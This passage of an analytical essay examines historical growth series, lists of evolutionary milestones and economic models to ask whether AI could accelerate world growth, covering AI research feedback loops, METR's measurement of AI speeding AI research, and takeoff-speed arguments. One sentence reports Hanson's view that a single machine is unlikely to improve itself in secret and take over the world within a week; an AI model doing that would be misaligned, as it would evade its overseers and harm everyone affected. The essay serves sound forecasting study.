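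Morris argues that even large errors in the early war and information scores hardly change the index, because those scores are so small. This is a reasonable defence for his purpose of finding out when the West was ahead of the East and when it was behind, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the index to measure how much growth accelerated.

### Social complexity in the Seshat data

Seshat: Global History Databank is a collection of coded data on past societies, with entries for each century. As Shin (2020) describes, Peter Turchin and colleagues combined 51 of its variables into nine characteristics, such as population, territory, levels of administration, writing and money. They calculated the single score that best summarised all nine. This score accounted for 77% of the variation between societies and almost always rose over time.

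Wand and Hoyer (2022), in *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, tested whether this rise took about as long in different places. They aligned the regions by setting each one's year zero at the century when its complexity first passed a threshold. They kept only the period around year zero that had no conquest or other sharp break, since a conquered region can suddenly take on its conqueror's complexity. The aligned data fitted an S-curve well, with complexity staying low, rising rapidly for about 800 years and then levelling off. When they fitted the curve to half of the data, it predicted about three quarters of the variation in the other half.

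This is evidence that complexity grew in bursts that came well after farming began. Wand and Hoyer cite a separate study of places where states arose independently. It found that the first states appeared an average of about 3,400 years after people came to rely on farming.

But the method partly creates the S-shape. Wand and Hoyer had to leave out 12 of the 30 regions, including all those in North America and Oceania, because those regions never passed the threshold. As in the radiocarbon study of eight regions, choosing series that go from low to high guarantees a rise in the middle. The upper plateau may also reflect the scoring, because a society that already has writing, coins and officials can't gain them again. Nor did every remaining region follow the pattern. Complexity on the Kachi Plain, in modern Pakistan, fell after about 1900 BCE and recovered more than a thousand years later.

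### How the patterns compare

| Series | Accelerations | Plateau before 1800? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per person (Morris) | one sharp, with industry; a gradual rise after farming | yes, from Roman times to about 1700 |
| Social-development index (Morris) | one sharp, with industry | yes, over the same period |
| Social complexity (Seshat) | one, at different dates in different regions | yes; the data end before industry |
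| World power (Lima) | one, slowing after about 1970 | unknown; the data start in 1800 |

None of these series shows two sharp accelerations like those in Hanson's account. This is only weak evidence against the farming acceleration, because farming mainly affected population growth, which the two longest series leave out or give little weight. The plateau in Morris's figures doesn't refute a single accelerating curve for total output, because world population more than doubled between 1 CE and 1500 while energy per person stagnated.

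The series are also less independent of GWP than they look. Morris used Maddison's population figures to estimate energy use in 1800 and 1900, and cited Maddison's income estimates to support his own figure for 1700. Lima's early population figures come from Our World in Data. Seshat's score is based on the project's own reading of historical and archaeological research, but it includes population estimates. The coal tonnages, shipwrecks and lead pollution are the most independent evidence. They confirm that growth sped up greatly with industry and that the Roman economy rose and fell, but they don't show whether world growth sped up with farming.

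### Lists of turning points

Another approach is to list major turning points in history and measure the gaps between them. Roodman traces this idea to François Meyer, who in 1947 picked four upswings in human development, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is roughly 40% as long as the one before. If that pattern held, the next upswing would have come around 2010, and infinitely many more would follow by about 2180.

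Later writers began with much earlier events. Theodore Modis published a list of milestones in 2002, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil made famous in *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil's version has 27 entries, from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

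Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, fitted the same kind of curve to both lists in three steps:

1. For each milestone, he divided 1 by the number of years until the next one. This gives a rate, such as 0.01 a year if the next milestone came a century later.
2. He assumed that the rate depends on a power of the time left until some end date.
3. He chose the end date that gave the best fit.

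For the Modis–Kurzweil list, the result is approximately:

milestones per year = 2.05 / (2029 − year)

The curve gives a rate of about one milestone per thousand years in 29 CE, 2,000 years before its end date of 2029, and about one per century in 1829. It accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the logarithms of the rates. An exponential curve, which is how Kurzweil had described the pattern, accounts for only 28%. Panov's list gives almost the same equation, with an end date of 2027.

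Korotayev doesn't expect technology to speed up by orders of magnitude around 2029. He compares the milestones with world population, which stopped following its own hyperbolic curve decades before the singularity. He reads the date as a sign that a long acceleration is giving way to a slowdown, and thinks this change has already begun. His evidence for the slowdown comes from studies which find that economic growth and technical progress have slowed since the 1970s, since the fitted curve itself only accelerates.

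### How memory can create an acceleration

People remember recent events better and divide them more finely. In the Modis–Kurzweil list, the first mammals, birds and dinosaurs share one entry, while the twentieth century alone fills about three. Many of the older entries also mark branches in the lineage leading to humans, such as the first apes, so a list that followed the ancestors of oak trees would have different gaps between entries.

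A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an important event happens every ten years, with no acceleration. Someone compiling a list includes one in three events from the past century, but only one in 30 from the centuries before, and so on.

| Years before the list | Events that happened | Share listed | Events listed | Average gap in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 3 | 30,000 years |
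| 10,000 to 1,000 | 900 | 1 in 300 | 3 | 3,000 years |
| 1,000 to 100 | 90 | 1 in 30 | 3 | 300 years |
| 100 to 10 | 9 | 1 in 3 | 3 | 30 years |

The gaps shrink tenfold from each row to the next, although events happened at a constant rate throughout. If the listed events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that each is 46% as old as the one before, they fit this curve perfectly:

listed events per year = 1.87 / (years before the list)

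This is a hyperbola with its singularity at the date the list was written. Its constant of 1.87 is close to the 2.05 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and the 1.89 for Panov's. The constant depends only on how many events the list includes for each tenfold change in age, which is three here and about three in the Modis–Kurzweil list.

The curve's extremely good fit to these lists isn't strong evidence either. The gaps between milestones range from billions of years to a few decades, and the gap after a milestone can't be longer than the time from that milestone to the end of the list. Even if the gaps typically missed the curve by 50%, the curve would still account for about 99% of the variation in their logarithms.

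### The reply from independent lists

Korotayev had "serious doubts" about how Panov and Modis chose and dated their milestones. He changed his mind when the two lists gave nearly the same equation. Modis and Panov didn't know of each other's work and had no source in common. Modis used works in English, while most of Panov's sources were Russian. The lists differ in length, and only one milestone has the same name and date in both.

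This is good evidence that neither compiler copied the other and that nobody adjusted the dates to fit a curve, but it doesn't remove a bias that both compilers shared. Both wrote in the early 2000s, knew most about recent centuries, and chose a few dozen events to cover billions of years. The example above shows that people who work this way can get the same shape, a similar constant and an end date near their own time, even if they choose completely different events.

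The agreement on the end date is also weaker than it seems. Panov used a different method on his own list and got 2004, around the time he was writing. Korotayev accepts that the near match with von Foerster's 2026 involves a good deal of coincidence.

Lists compiled in other periods would be a better test. If memory creates the pattern, an older list should give an earlier date for the singularity. The historian Henry Adams tried something similar in 1909 and, according to Korotayev, got 1921 from one calculation and 2025 from another. Only the first date fits the memory explanation, so this case doesn't settle the matter. A compiler could also decide in advance what counts as a milestone and apply that rule equally to every period, but it would be hard to find a rule that works for both bacteria and computers.

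Lists of evolutionary milestones add very little to the evidence from population, output and energy, because a steady series of events could produce almost the same curve. Evolution may still have accelerated. Life existed for about three billion years before the first multicellular organisms on the Modis–Kurzweil list, and better memory of recent events can't explain all of that delay.

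## Whether AI shares the causes of past accelerations

Economic growth has sped up before, but whether AI could speed it up again depends on what caused those accelerations. The main possible causes are more people producing ideas, output that supported still more of those people, release from the limits of a fixed input such as land, faster spread of knowledge, and a new method of production that replaced the old one.

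### AI systems as researchers

The closest parallel is with the feedback loop between population and ideas. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of technology depends on the number of researchers, R, and falls as ideas get harder to find:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

Ord shows what happens if AI systems do all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. Research labour is then R = C × A, and substituting it gives:

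growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If computing power stays constant, this is the equation growth rate = s × level^B, with B = λ − β, so growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, and progress speeds up if their extra work outweighs the added difficulty of the next improvement.

The result depends heavily on β. Suppose no research is duplicated (λ = 1). With a β of 0.2, Jones's estimate for computer chips, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 1.7 times as fast. With a β of 3, his estimate for the whole US economy, each doubling cuts the rate of progress to a quarter. Neither estimate is for AI software, and Ord warns that measurements of AI ability are too rough to settle a case near the boundary.

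This condition is stricter than the one for a Malthusian economy, where a 1% improvement in technology could support about 3% more people. A 1% improvement in efficiency adds only 1% more AI researchers unless someone also buys more chips.

The loop could also fail for other reasons. If people still have to do an essential part of the research, R no longer rises in step with efficiency. Experiments need chips too, so AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for the same machines, which would lower λ. Software may also have a maximum efficiency on any given hardware. However, the equation describes growth only in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

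### Turning output into more workers

The population loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI could repair it, because a richer economy can buy more chips. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out when this would make growth accelerate:

λ/β + k > 1

Here k measures how strongly output responds to everything that investment can increase. If people are still essential, those inputs are mainly machines and buildings, and k is about one third. Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/β to be 0.32 for the US economy, so k + λ/β is about 0.65 and growth doesn't explode. If AI can do all human work, investment can increase labour too, so k is close to 1 and the sum is about 1.3.

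Growth can therefore explode through the whole economy even when ideas are too hard to find for the software loop alone to cause an explosion, since extra output also pays for more machines. But replacing half of all labour would not quite be enough. If machines earn a third of income and labour two thirds, it would raise k to about 0.67 and the total to just under 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could accelerate without new ideas. They calculate that output could grow by more than 30% a year with technology frozen if an AI worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on chip prices at the time and an estimate of the brain's computing speed. At that cost, an economy would have to invest about 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate for Western countries. The weak point is the $15,000 estimate,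 which assumes software as efficient as the brain and covers computing and electricity but not robot bodies.

Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They report that Davidson tentatively gave 30%, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI arriving. They take regulation seriously as an obstacle, but think that blocking AI permanently would usually require lasting cooperation between countries.

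### Release from a fixed input

Farming let people get more food from the same land, and coal gave them heat and power without using more forest. AI would remove a different limit on growth, the number of people. That limit matters more as population growth slows.

AI doesn't supply food or energy by itself, though, and it needs a lot of electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu count land, energy and capital that is slow to build among the main reasons to doubt explosive growth. Their condition allows for some of these limits, because growth still explodes with k as low as 0.68. Chips are the more immediate constraint. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

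### Weak links between tasks

Several growth economists treat human labour as the most important limit, because automating most tasks may not be enough to accelerate growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. Computers do calculations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth doing.

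Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had earlier modeled this point. In their model, tasks that are essential but hard to improve hold back the whole economy, so growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly everything. However, growth could explode if AI automated all production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how strong this effect could be. Suppose that AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, while output of every other task stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of:

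(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. The table applies the formula to three cases.

| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all labour (33% of costs) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
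| Nearly everything (95% of costs) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which gives small gains until very few tasks are left. But in the formula, the workers and machines that AI frees stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the gain in the middle row would be about 78% instead of 19%. That would still be a one-time rise in output, not an explosion.

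Weak links also affect how completely AI could replace the old way of producing. Farming displaced foraging because the two competed for the same land and labour. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines compete with people in this way within each task, but different tasks depend on one another. The model combines tasks with the same type of formula Hanson used to combine growth modes, and a σ of 0.3 corresponds to an exponent of about −2.3. Hanson's fits gave exponents of 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. When the exponent is negative, the scarcer input limits output, so AI can't take over the economy while people still do some essential tasks, however much work it does.

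### How fast the weak links could disappear

Automation has driven growth for decades without speeding it up. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. With their most cautious value of σ, the estimate falls to 57%.

They simulate two cases for the future. If automation continues along its historical path, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

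In the version of the model where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, the long-run outcome depends mainly on how fast that share shrinks. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, growth eventually explodes if the share falls by more than about 1.75% a year. They estimate that it falls by 1.7% a year in US business and 4% in the computer industry. These estimates are rough because they come from asking ChatGPT how far businesses had automated each of a long list of tasks in past years. The slow start is a more reliable result than the long-run forecast, since growth would still take many decades to become extreme if the share fell only slightly faster than the threshold.

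*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups to weak links. The survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues) supports this, since experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how fast AI would progress. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the spread of published forecasts to their assumptions about AI's capabilities. The high forecasts assume AI that can learn almost any intellectual task, and most economists' forecasts don't. Both explanations can be right, because forecasters who assume the same AI can still disagree about its effects.

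### Faster spread of knowledge

Improvements to AI can spread much faster than farming or industry did. A company that improves an AI system can copy the new version to any data centre with suitable chips almost at once, whereas each human researcher has to learn a discovery separately.

Secrecy slows the spread of ideas between companies. The AI company Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Kremer's model treats all inventors as one pool, but competing companies that hide their methods divide inventors into several smaller pools.

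Chips are also concentrated in a few countries. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Countries without many chips can use AI over the internet, but they are less able to run large numbers of AI systems as researchers themselves.

### How short the loop can get

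In Jones's equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a new AI system has to be ready before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a singularity.

Under his theorem, AI ability goes to infinity by a definite date if and only if two conditions hold. The lengths of all future cycles must add up to a finite time, and the improvements must add up without limit.

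Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI takes over the work behind Moore's Law, and each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers. The first doubling takes 2 years, the second 1 year, the third half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only 4 years in total, so computing speed would reach a singularity at that point.

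Cycles that get shorter too slowly don't produce a singularity. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each cycle brings a gigantic improvement. A minimum cycle length also prevents a singularity. Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months. The fourth doubling is the first to take that long, and it ends after 3.75 years. From then on, speed doubles four times a year, which is exponential growth of 16-fold a year.

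Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. Improving how companies train models takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. He considers the following sequence plausible:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
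2. AI does more and more of it, cycles get shorter, and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Cycles reach their minimum length, and AI improves exponentially at a machine pace.
4. Further improvements run out, and AI ability levels off.

The length of a human generation similarly limited population growth. AI could have a much shorter cycle, which would be enough for a large acceleration even without a singularity. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as humans make in a decade.

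### What current measurements show

The supply of AI labour is growing far faster than the human population ever did. The research group Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power over that year. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart 2026) reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future if they run on cheap models.

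But the growth in computing capacity is weak evidence that the loop between output and workers has restarted. World output is growing by only about 3% a year, too slowly to explain it. Capacity is growing so quickly because companies are spending a larger share of their money on chips and the chips are getting better. Like the share of people doing research, the share spent on chips can't rise forever.

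AI is also quickly getting better at research work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure tasks by how long people take to finish them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubling about every four months. The updated chart adds much longer tasks and shows some abilities still improving exponentially. Models are weaker at judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Ord points out that even an infinite task length would show only that AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested.

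METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on well-specified tasks since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

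The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence. Other analyses of the data put it at 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A single doubling of the pace also does not show whether λ is greater than β, because AI could speed up research once, as it takes over more tasks, even if each later improvement were harder to find.

National accounts don't show faster growth yet. The International Monetary Fund forecasts world growth of 3.1% in 2026, below the 2000–2019 average of 3.7%. US growth is near 2% a year, well below Jones and Tonetti's fast case, which starts at 4.2%. Their slow case is almost impossible to test this early, because it would add only a few tenths of a percentage point over several decades.

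### The causes compared

| Cause of past accelerations | Does AI share it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| More producers of ideas | Partly | AI speeds up research with checkable results, but people still supply much of the judgment |
| Output that becomes more producers | Partly | Money can buy AI labour quickly, but the loop closes only if AI can replace people in nearly all tasks |
| Release from the limited number of people | Partly | AI can do more of the work, but the remaining human tasks may hold back the rest |
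| More food or energy from the same land | Not shared | AI uses energy and doesn't supply it, though it might help people find new sources |
| Faster spread of knowledge | Shared | Companies can copy an improved system almost at once, despite secrecy and unequal access to chips |
| Replacement of the old way of producing | Partly | AI can replace people within a task, but different tasks still depend on one another |

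## What a few past transitions can say about the speed of an AI takeoff

Most of the causes of past accelerations apply only partly to AI, so comparing causes can't settle how likely another acceleration is. The alternative is the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases without considering causes. According to Roodman, Kahneman and Tversky found in 1979 that experts forecast more accurately when they added this view to their knowledge of the case. Project managers and forecasters of current affairs have since adopted the method. They can usually find many similar cases, but there are only two or three in the history of world growth.

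### Which cases to count

The narrowest reference class contains only the transitions to farming and industry. Hanson sometimes adds the appearance of the first humans. A reader commenting on *The Weak Inside View*, a 2008 reply to Hanson by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected that anyone who looked closely could find many more shifts, beginning with multicellular life.

A much wider class would contain all major technologies. IEEE Spectrum names fire, writing, computers and plastics as great innovations that mattered far less for growth than the ones behind farming and industry. If we add language, cities and electricity, two of the nine innovations (those behind farming and industry) sped up growth, or 22%. But this figure estimates the chance that AI would speed up growth if it were an innovation of that rank, while a count of past accelerations estimates the chance of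 another one from any cause.

One could reasonably drop plastics from the list because AI might replace workers and plastics can't. But this reason depends on how AI works, so choosing the reference class still requires the inside view.

### Centuries or doublings

Two accelerations have occurred in the 12,000 years since 10,000 BCE, an average of one every 60 centuries. If an acceleration is equally likely in every century, the chance of another by 2100 is about 1.2%.

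Now suppose that an acceleration is equally likely in every doubling of world output. Output has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE, which makes one acceleration every 7.7 doublings. If the world economy keeps growing at 3.1% a year, it will double another 3.3 times by 2100. The chance is then:

1 − e^(−3.3 / 7.7) = about 34%

The same two events therefore give chances that differ by a factor of almost 30. The table repeats the calculation for other ways of counting. Its last two rows use Hanson's numbers of doublings, which are doublings of brain size for the period before humans.

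| Period | Accelerations counted | Chance by 2100, counting centuries | Chance by 2100, counting doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 10,000 BCE | farming, industry | 1.2% | 34% |
| Since 10,000 BCE | industry only | 0.6% | 19% |
| Past 2 million years | farming, industry | 0.007% | 22% |
| Past 550 million years | first humans, farming, industry | 0.00004% | 21% |

The second row leaves out farming because the period starts just as farming does, so counting it would make accelerations look more frequent than they were. As the period gets longer, the estimates based on doublings stay between 19% and 34%, while those based on centuries fall almost to zero.

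The main argument for counting doublings is that a larger economy has more people trying new things. Hanson suggests that the number of chances to discover a new growth mode could be proportional to the economy's size. If so, each doubling would be more likely to bring a transition than the one before, because at a steady growth rate each doubling takes the same amount of time but happens in an economy twice as large.

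Christiano makes a related argument in *Hyperbolic growth*. Someone in 10,000 BCE who saw the economy doubling every 4,000 years could have dated the Industrial Revolution fairly well by predicting that it was a few doublings away. Applying the same rule in 2017, he expected the world economy to be doubling every few years within 20 to 80 years. But the rule benefits from hindsight, since nobody in 10,000 BCE knew that "a few" was the right number.

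Counting centuries makes more sense if something outside the economy sets off a transition, as the end of the last ice age may have done for farming.

I think doublings are the better unit for an acceleration that AI might cause, because AI depends on research and investment, and both grow with the economy. But using doublings makes the result depend on a growth forecast. If world growth slowed to 1% a year, output would double only about once by 2100, and the chance in the first row would fall from 34% to 13%.

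### How much faster growth might become

Past transitions are a poorer guide to the size of the next speed-up. Hanson's ratios give a new doubling time of weeks or months, but his other fit to the same data allows for up to four years.

Ege Erdil's *Phase transitions and AGI* argues that a new mode of growth would very probably be at least three times as fast as the current one, and so treats lasting world growth above 10% a year as roughly equivalent to a transition. This threshold is reasonable for recognizing a transition, but it isn't a finding from history, because the reference class includes only large speed-ups.

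### Christiano's test of a slow takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last, from minutes or days for a fast one to decades or centuries for a slow one. But it is often unclear when a takeoff has begun or ended. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano instead defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth in a slow takeoff would therefore average about 19% a year, six times today's rate, over those four years before it reached 100%.

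Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks weaker AI systems will transform the world before anyone builds a very powerful one. In his view, people who expect a fast takeoff believe something will make the weaker systems far less useful.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied a general form of this test in its search for abrupt doublings. The Industrial Revolution passes, so by this standard it was slow. Two doublings fail, one between 10,000 and 4000 BCE and the other between 4000 and 3000 BCE.

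The next table shows what a repeat of past transitions would look like now. It scales down past doubling times so that the first one in each row equals today's 23 years. The industrial figures come from Christiano's list of doublings since 1 CE. The two farming rows differ only in the assumed growth rate of foragers' output.

| Transition copied | Past doubling times (years) | Scaled to today (years) | Result |
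|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40 | 23, 14, 4.6, 2.3, 0.9 | slow |
| Farming, with foragers doubling every 45,000 years (AI Impacts) | 45,000, 6,000, 1,000 | 23, 3.1, 0.5 | narrowly fast |
| Farming, with foragers doubling every 224,000 years (Hanson) | 224,000, 6,000, 1,000 | 23, 0.6, 0.1 | fast |

If growth were steady within each doubling, even the slow case would have only about a year and a half between the end of the first four-year doubling and the start of the first one-year doubling. In the middle row, the first one-year doubling would start about five months before any four-year doubling was complete.

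The two farming rows depend on the least reliable population figures in the record. If foragers were already doubling every 1,700 years, as Zahid and colleagues found in Wyoming and Colorado, a later doubling in 1,000 years would pass the test easily. So the only good evidence on abruptness comes from the industrial transition, which was gradual.

AI could still accelerate growth more abruptly than industry did. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. By the time it makes up a tenth of output, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds about 10. He thinks this would probably still be a slow takeoff.

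Whether the takeoff is slow or fast depends on how quickly the automated part grows. Suppose it starts at a tenth of output and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. If the automated part doubles every year, the takeoff is slow, because total output more than doubles over the next four years without doubling in any single year. If it doubles every six months, the takeoff is fast. This calculation assumes that the two parts don't depend on each other. If the automated part needed human work to be useful, growth would rise more gradually.

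Output may also be the wrong thing to measure. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow could depend on which of several reasonable values one gives to AI's work on AI research compared with other mental work. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* rejects output as a measure of takeoff altogether. One commenter there adds that if a pandemic or economic crisis came first, economists could reasonably mistake an early sign of takeoff, such as several years of very fast growth, for recovery and noise.

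### How writers have used the argument

Hanson uses the history to forecast a change that is very fast but involves the whole economy. In IEEE Spectrum, he says a single machine is unlikely to soon improve itself in secret and take over the world within a week. He expects many machine workers to trade with people, and owners of land or of businesses that make or supply machines to gain greatly. If machines took over every task, most people could no longer live on their wages.

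Past transitions give little support to the idea that participation would be widely shared. Farming and industry both spread through whole economies, but farmers displaced most of the world's foragers.

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky complains that Hanson is only extending the same graph. Yudkowsky bases his own prediction of a speed-up on what he thinks AI could do, and he sees no way to settle a disagreement between two methods this different.

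At the start of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom repeats Hanson's two-week doubling time for the world economy, grants that it seems fantastic, and adds that people in earlier eras might have found today's growth just as absurd. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses fast growth because it sounds ridiculous, but it doesn't show that such growth is likely.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, uses the history to answer the objection that AI would have to break a long pattern of constant growth, and that forecasts of such a break therefore need exceptionally strong evidence. His reply holds whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps, because either way it has not been constant over the long run. His positive case comes mainly from growth models in which AI automates both research and production.

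Karnofsky also quotes Hanson's calculation for a relatively slow new growth mode. If output doubled every two years and the mode lasted twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would still end after forty years.

Recent forecasts mostly start from AI rather than past transitions, and economists' forecasts are far lower. In the 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist, AI company employee and skilled forecaster all expected US growth of about 2.5% a year. Economists gave an average 14% chance to a scenario in which AI outperforms people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030, and even in that scenario their median forecast was only 3.5% a year. That would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast, which is far short of a new growth mode. Coey notes that in one prominent economic model, a growth explosion becomes detectable only after 2100.

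### Objections and replies

Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If accelerations are random and equally likely in each doubling, two in 15.5 doublings give a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 78% for the chance of another by 2100. Counting by centuries instead of doublings gives a range of 0.15% to 4.4%. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI* suspected that the word "phase" makes unrelated events look like the result of a single law. Erdil replied that every forecast needs some model, and that assuming today's growth will last forever is a model too. I agree, but a model based on so little data should change people's opinions only slightly.

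Another problem is that researchers chose the cases after seeing the results. This matters little for estimating how often growth speeds up, provided that the count includes all the periods when it didn't. It matters more for claims that AI resembles the past cases. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, points out that nobody has a good account of what made those two periods special. Without one, it is hard to say whether AI belongs with them.

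There may also be a selection effect, because only a society that has already grown a great deal has economists to study its growth. If most intelligent species never got beyond foraging, the few that did would overestimate how easily accelerations happen. This is a fair reason to lower the estimates, though nobody can say by how much. It applies less to farming, because people in several regions took it up independently, and one would have been enough to produce economists.

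Physical limits are a stronger objection to very long booms than to another acceleration. Naudé (2023), in *Melancholy Hues*, argues that growth can't continue indefinitely and that the environmental damage it causes will lead to a collapse. People use about 19 terawatts of power, while about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use rose in step with output, it would equal all of that sunlight after roughly 13 doublings. That would take 300 years at today's growth rate, 13 years if output doubled annually, and six months if it doubled every two weeks. Pollution or shortages could stop growth much earlier. Even so, the economy could double several times very quickly before it ran out of energy.

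The objection I find most convincing is that evidence about AI itself should count for more than two events in the distant past. Erdil's post explains how to combine the two kinds of evidence. He gives a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings, or odds of about 1 to 6. Raising that to even odds would take evidence six times as likely to appear if a transition were near as if it were not. In 2022 he thought the evidence from progress in AI was nowhere near that strong, though a year later he and Besiroglu gave about even odds of explosive growth this century.

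The starting estimate matters less as the direct evidence gets stronger. Evidence that is four times as likely to appear if another transition is coming than if it isn't would raise a 34% chance to 68%, but a 1.2% chance to only 5%. Evidence that is 100 times as likely would raise them to 98% and 55%. People who disagree about how to count past transitions could therefore still agree that another one is likely if AI began to replace workers and researchers across most of the economy.
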